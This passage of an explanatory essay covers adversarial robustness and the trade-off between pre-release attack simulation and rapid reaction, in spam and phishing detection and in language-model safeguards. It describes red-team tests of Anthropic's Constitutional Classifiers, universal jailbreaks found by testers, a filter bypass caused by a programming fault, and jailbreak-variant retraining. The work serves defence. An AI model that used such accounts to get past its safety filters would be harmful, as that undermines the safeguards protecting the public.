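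A perturbation set can also be too large. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8.4. But drawing a stroke over ten black pixels, which can turn a 1 into a 7, moves it only 3.2. A classifier trained to ignore every change up to a distance of 8.4 would have to ignore the stroke and label the 7 as a 1.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes attacks of this kind on the concentric spheres. The classifier uses only some of the coordinates. The attacker changes the others until the point lies on the other sphere, which changes the correct label but cannot change the classifier's output. Some of the altered CIFAR-10 images that fooled human judges raise the same problem.

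### Theorems and current experience

Recent theory addresses limits in a wider range of cases. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that small damaging changes to the input exist for convolutional networks with random weights, at any fixed depth and any width. Because these networks are untrained, the result shows that the vulnerability can exist before training, but not that training can't remove it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends Bubeck and Sellke's law to more types of data, including examples that depend on one another, and to classifiers with several outputs. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case their proof left open, in which the weights can be any size.

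No training method can get around these theorems where their assumptions hold, but it is much less certain that the assumptions describe real data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

Other limits are known only from experience. No theorem explains why the CIFAR-10 record has not improved since 2024, and the estimated ceiling near 90% comes from extending a fitted curve. A better training method, or data that represent the classes more fully, could beat the record or show that the estimate is wrong. Safeguards for language models have also failed repeatedly, but no one has proved that they must. The geometry results can't be applied directly to these safeguards because the results require a stated measure of distance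 between inputs, which prompts lack.

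## Preparing in advance or reacting quickly in deployed systems

No known method makes a filter for emails, programs or prompts fully robust, so anyone who runs such a filter has to expect some attacks to succeed. The designer can look for weaknesses and fix them before deployment, or focus on detecting successful attacks afterwards and repairing the filter quickly.

### The case for simulating attacks first

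*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes what usually happens as a reactive arms race. The attacker studies the system and devises an attack, the designer studies the attack and retrains the classifier or adds features that can detect it, and the cycle repeats. The paper recommends that the designer act as both attacker and defender before release, by running a security evaluation, fixing any serious weakness and retesting the system.

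In their 2014 article on security evaluation, Biggio and colleagues argue that preparing in advance slows the arms race without ending it. Attackers need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness the designer hasn't already fixed, so the classifier stays useful for longer and needs attention less often.

Suppose a spammer needs s days to find a disguise that works, and the designer needs r days to notice it and update the filter. If the spammer starts looking for a new disguise only when the old one fails, disguised spam gets through for a share r/(s + r) of the time. With s = 1 and r = 7, that share is 88%. Preparation that raises s to 30 days cuts the share to 19%. Reacting within one day, without preparation, cuts it to 50%, and doing both cuts it to 3%. A spammer who keeps a second disguise in reserve would get spam through more of the time.

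The Cagliari group gives reasons for its claim but doesn't measure how much preparation slows attackers down. Image spam declined after designers responded with new filters, but this doesn't settle the question because the cause is debatable, according to Roli and colleagues. The filters may have deterred spammers, or the images may have required too much time and bandwidth.

Roli and colleagues acknowledged that simulation does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. In a 2014 article with the same main title, *Pattern recognition systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli argued that designers need both to prepare in advance and to react quickly. They also pointed out that an attacker may get past a complex system through a trivial fault in a part that involves no learning, such as the software that reads the input file.

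### A defender who learns only from attacks

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) questioned the common view that preparing in advance is always better than reacting. Their model concerns a company's security budget, not a classifier. In a simplified version, the company divides a budget B among several routes into its systems, and each unit spent on a route adds one unit to the attacker's cost of using it. In each round, the company allocates its budget, and the attacker sees the allocation and chooses a route. The company then learns which route the attacker used, but not what the attacker gained or which other routes exist.

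The company gives each known route a share of the budget proportional to kⁿ, where n is the number of attacks on that route so far and k is above 1. If k is 1.5 and attackers have used one route three times and another once, the shares are 69% and 31%. In the full method, k moves closer to 1 as the rounds go on.

The gradual shift matters because if the company moved its whole budget to the route of the latest attack, every other route would be undefended, and the attacker could alternate between routes. The retrained filter in Dalvi and colleagues' game had a similar problem, because spammers kept returning to words it had just started treating as legitimate again.

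Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit per round ends up close to what it would be against the best fixed budget, even one chosen with full knowledge of the attacks to come. With E routes and T rounds, the difference in this simplified version is at most

B√(log E / 2T) + B(log E + 1)/T

For ten routes, this is 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and less than 4% after 1,000. The proof holds even if the attacker isn't rational.

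A learning defender can also do better than one who plans with poor information. Suppose only one of ten routes leads to anything valuable, but the planner doesn't know which and splits the defense budget equally among them. An attacker on the valuable route then meets only a tenth of the resistance that the full budget could have provided there. The learning defender finds out which route matters by watching attackers, and doesn't use any of the budget on attacks that don't happen.

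The result assumes that the defender observes the attacks, survives each of them, and can move the budget without penalty. It also assumes that spending raises the attacker's cost gradually. Classifiers meet these conditions only in part. The designer learns of missed attacks only through user reports or later review, and an attacker may be able to use a new disguise with almost no effort until the designer retrains. A defender who does nearly as well as the best fixed plan may also still do badly, if every fixed plan does badly.

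### What attackers do in practice

Reacting works better if real attackers are less capable than simulated ones. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by the kind of calculated changes to inputs that most research focuses on. It also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

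This is good evidence that simple methods work against a commercial system, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. The sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page calculated well enough for the detector to confidently label it legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

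*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on the claim that attackers don't compute gradients, citing the earlier finding without reporting a new search for evidence. It adds that outsiders can't see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector, and that these detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the general argument by saying that attackers could search by trial and error instead. Evidence that nobody computes gradients therefore doesn't show that a system is safe from a patient search.

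Retraining makes such a search harder because what the attacker has learned goes out of date. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) faults earlier reviews for leaving out the fact that modern detectors change, and considers evasion especially impractical against those that do. But retraining only helps against attacks that depended on details of the old classifier. If a disguise works because no feature captures it, retraining on the same features won't stop it.

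Useful retraining also needs the right examples. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial phishing detector gets them. The detector blocks pages that strongly resemble a known brand's site but aren't the real site, and lets through pages with little resemblance. It queues the pages in between for security staff, who label them and pass the difficult ones on for training. This focuses human effort on pages the detector can't classify confidently, but staff never see the pages it misclassifies with high confidence.

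### Filters built from written rules

The safeguards around large language models are now a major test of both approaches. Since researchers got past twelve published defences in 2025, a safeguard's results on fixed lists of prompts count for less than the time skilled people have spent trying to get past it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published tests in which skilled people try to get past its own filters.

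Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, while acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The filters are made as follows:

1. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests on every listed topic, with harmful and harmless answers.
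2. Other programs multiply these examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known jailbreak styles. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The designers train one filter on prompts and another on answers, adding many ordinary requests so that the filters learn what to leave alone.

After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Because a single high estimate ends the answer permanently, training gradually shifts from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest one so far.

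This is preparation in the Cagliari group's sense, since the designers simulate attacks before release. It also lets them react quickly by adding a topic to the list and generating new training data.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The table shows how the main versions performed against testers looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most or all dangerous questions in a subject.

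| Version | Testing | Result | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 4,720 hours by people | no report got all ten answers in at least half the usual detail | about 44% |
| 2025 revised version | automated attempts | over 95% blocked, against 14% without the filters | 0.38 points more than without the filters |
| 2026 system | over 1,700 hours by people | nobody got all eight answers in full detail | 0.05% |

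The first two rows describe different systems, so the long human test of the prototype does not show that the version with the low refusal rate is robust. The prototype refused nearly half of all traffic, which no public service could accept. The revised version covered only chemical weapons and needed 23.7% more computation than the unprotected model. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, but Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

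Anthropic invited 405 people to test the prototype, told them how the system worked, and paid out $95,000 in total. About 183 of them took an active part. The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had caused the system to keep sending text after the output filter raised an alarm. Biggio and colleagues had warned about this kind of fault, which lies outside the learned component.

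A first-generation system did worse in later testing, when Cunningham and colleagues set it to refuse only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. In 695,000 queries, testers found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of these let them get all eight target answers in at least half the usual detail, and took an average of 27 hours each to find. The questions differed from those in the 2025 test, but the prototype's high refusal rate probably explains part of its strength.

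The first generation of filters checked prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was visible only when they were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with one that reads the answer alongside the prompt. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries. This was less than half the earlier rate, but that rate would have produced only about four, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Testers found only one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find.

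The new filter used about 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, the team added a first filter that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the new one. If the first filter uses a third as much compute per exchange as the new one and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the two together use 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the new filter on everything. Many false alarms from the first filter are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

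The first stage of the final system is a linear classifier on the protected model's internal activity. The second stage combines a similar classifier with a separate language model. The system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single filter that reads both prompt and answer. On real traffic, its refusal rate was 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Anthropic's own staff ran and reported these tests, and the results depend heavily on who the testers are. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from an intermediate version of the successor, but a footnote reports that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Successful attacks can also make the model less accurate. Under two attacks that got past the first generation, a Claude model's accuracy on difficult science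 questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

### From one observed attack to many

In the six-word example, a filter retrained on "pr1ze" missed the next disguise because it had learned only that one. A designer could instead generate similar disguises from it, such as "fr3e" and "cl1ck", and retrain the filter on all of them.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on jailbreaks. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of attack, had a language model generate about 1,000 variations on each kind, and retrained an input filter on the variations together with harmless requests. The success rate fell by 99.6% for further attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions of those attacks that the filter had not seen.

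A simpler defence, which blocked text matching certain patterns, did almost as well on the original attacks but much worse on the altered ones. Generating more variations helped the retrained filter considerably. The retrained filter was only slightly more likely than the original to refuse harmless requests, but this comparison may make the method look better than it is, because the retrained filter had seen ordinary conversations from the same collection as the test and the original filter probably had not.

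The altered attacks were also prepared in advance rather than designed against the updated filter, so the 93.6% figure is weak evidence of how the filter would perform once attackers adapt to it. The method also assumes that the designer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, because the designer can't learn from one that goes unnoticed. Barth and colleagues similarly assume that the defender sees each attack.

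### Measures around the classifier

A designer can also make attempts more expensive without improving the classifier. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth v. If the service closes the account after every failure, and a new account costs a, the attacker's expected profit per attempt is

pv − c − (1 − p)a

Suppose a filter misses 5% of attempts, each success earns the attacker $2, and each attempt costs 1 cent. Without account removal, the attacker makes 9 cents per attempt on average. Halving the misses cuts this to 4 cents, so the attacks continue. If the defender keeps the original filter but removes the account behind each caught attempt, and accounts cost 10 cents to replace, the attacker loses half a cent per attempt on average. The attacker then stops because attacking is unprofitable, as in the threshold game.

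Removing accounts achieves little if new accounts are nearly free or if one success is worth $1,000. It therefore helps more than a better classifier against attackers who make many attempts for a small gain each, but less against someone who needs to succeed only once and can pay for many tries.

Query limits work against attackers who learn by testing the filter. The search in the previous section took up to 14,000 trials, which would require 1,400 accounts if each were limited to ten. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks work less well on real cloud services than published success rates of over 95% suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, which uses its first layers to stop bulk attacks. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference.

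Queries are only part of an attacker's effort, however. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. A query limit will barely slow an expert who needs few queries or can practise on a similar detector elsewhere.

Monitoring shortens the time a working attack stays useful. If an attacker spends 27 hours finding a jailbreak and the designer blocks it after a day, the attacker has worked 27 hours for each day of use, compared with 18 minutes if the jailbreak lasts 90 days. Quick detection can therefore matter more than making the jailbreak twice as hard to find.

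Human review helps most when a decision can wait and there are few enough doubtful cases to check. At two minutes each, 9,000 uncertain pages a month take 300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Reviewers can do more good by starting with well-made phishing pages, because users are less likely to recognise them. Draganovic and colleagues showed phishing pages that had got past the commercial detector to 126 people who had not been told what the study was about. Most participants recognised the crude pages, but some of the well-made ones fooled nearly everyone, including people with IT expertise.

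*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) extends the case for such measures. It reviews published "real-world" attacks and suggests how the design of the surrounding system could have reduced the risk. In some of these attacks, academics targeted a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. That is a fair reason not to spend heavily on defending against every attack that researchers demonstrate, but it doesn't help predict what a determined attacker will try.

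### When one success is too many

Barth and colleagues say that reacting is poorly suited to catastrophic attacks because defenders have no "next round" in which to apply what they learned. A spam filter can miss a new disguise for a day with little harm, but once an attacker has instructions for making a weapon, closing the attacker's account does not take them back.

Reacting can still help if an attacker needs many successes to cause harm. Sharma and colleagues consider a process in which each step needs its own answer, and assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and every failed attempt gives the service an opportunity to notice the attack. Universal jailbreaks remove this protection because the same method works at every step, which is why Anthropic's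 tests concentrate on them.

Preparation doesn't remove the danger either, since the first catastrophic attack may be one the designer never simulated. The designer can reduce the possible damage by restricting who has access to the dangerous capability, or accept many more false alarms on the few subjects where a single successful attack could do irreversible harm.
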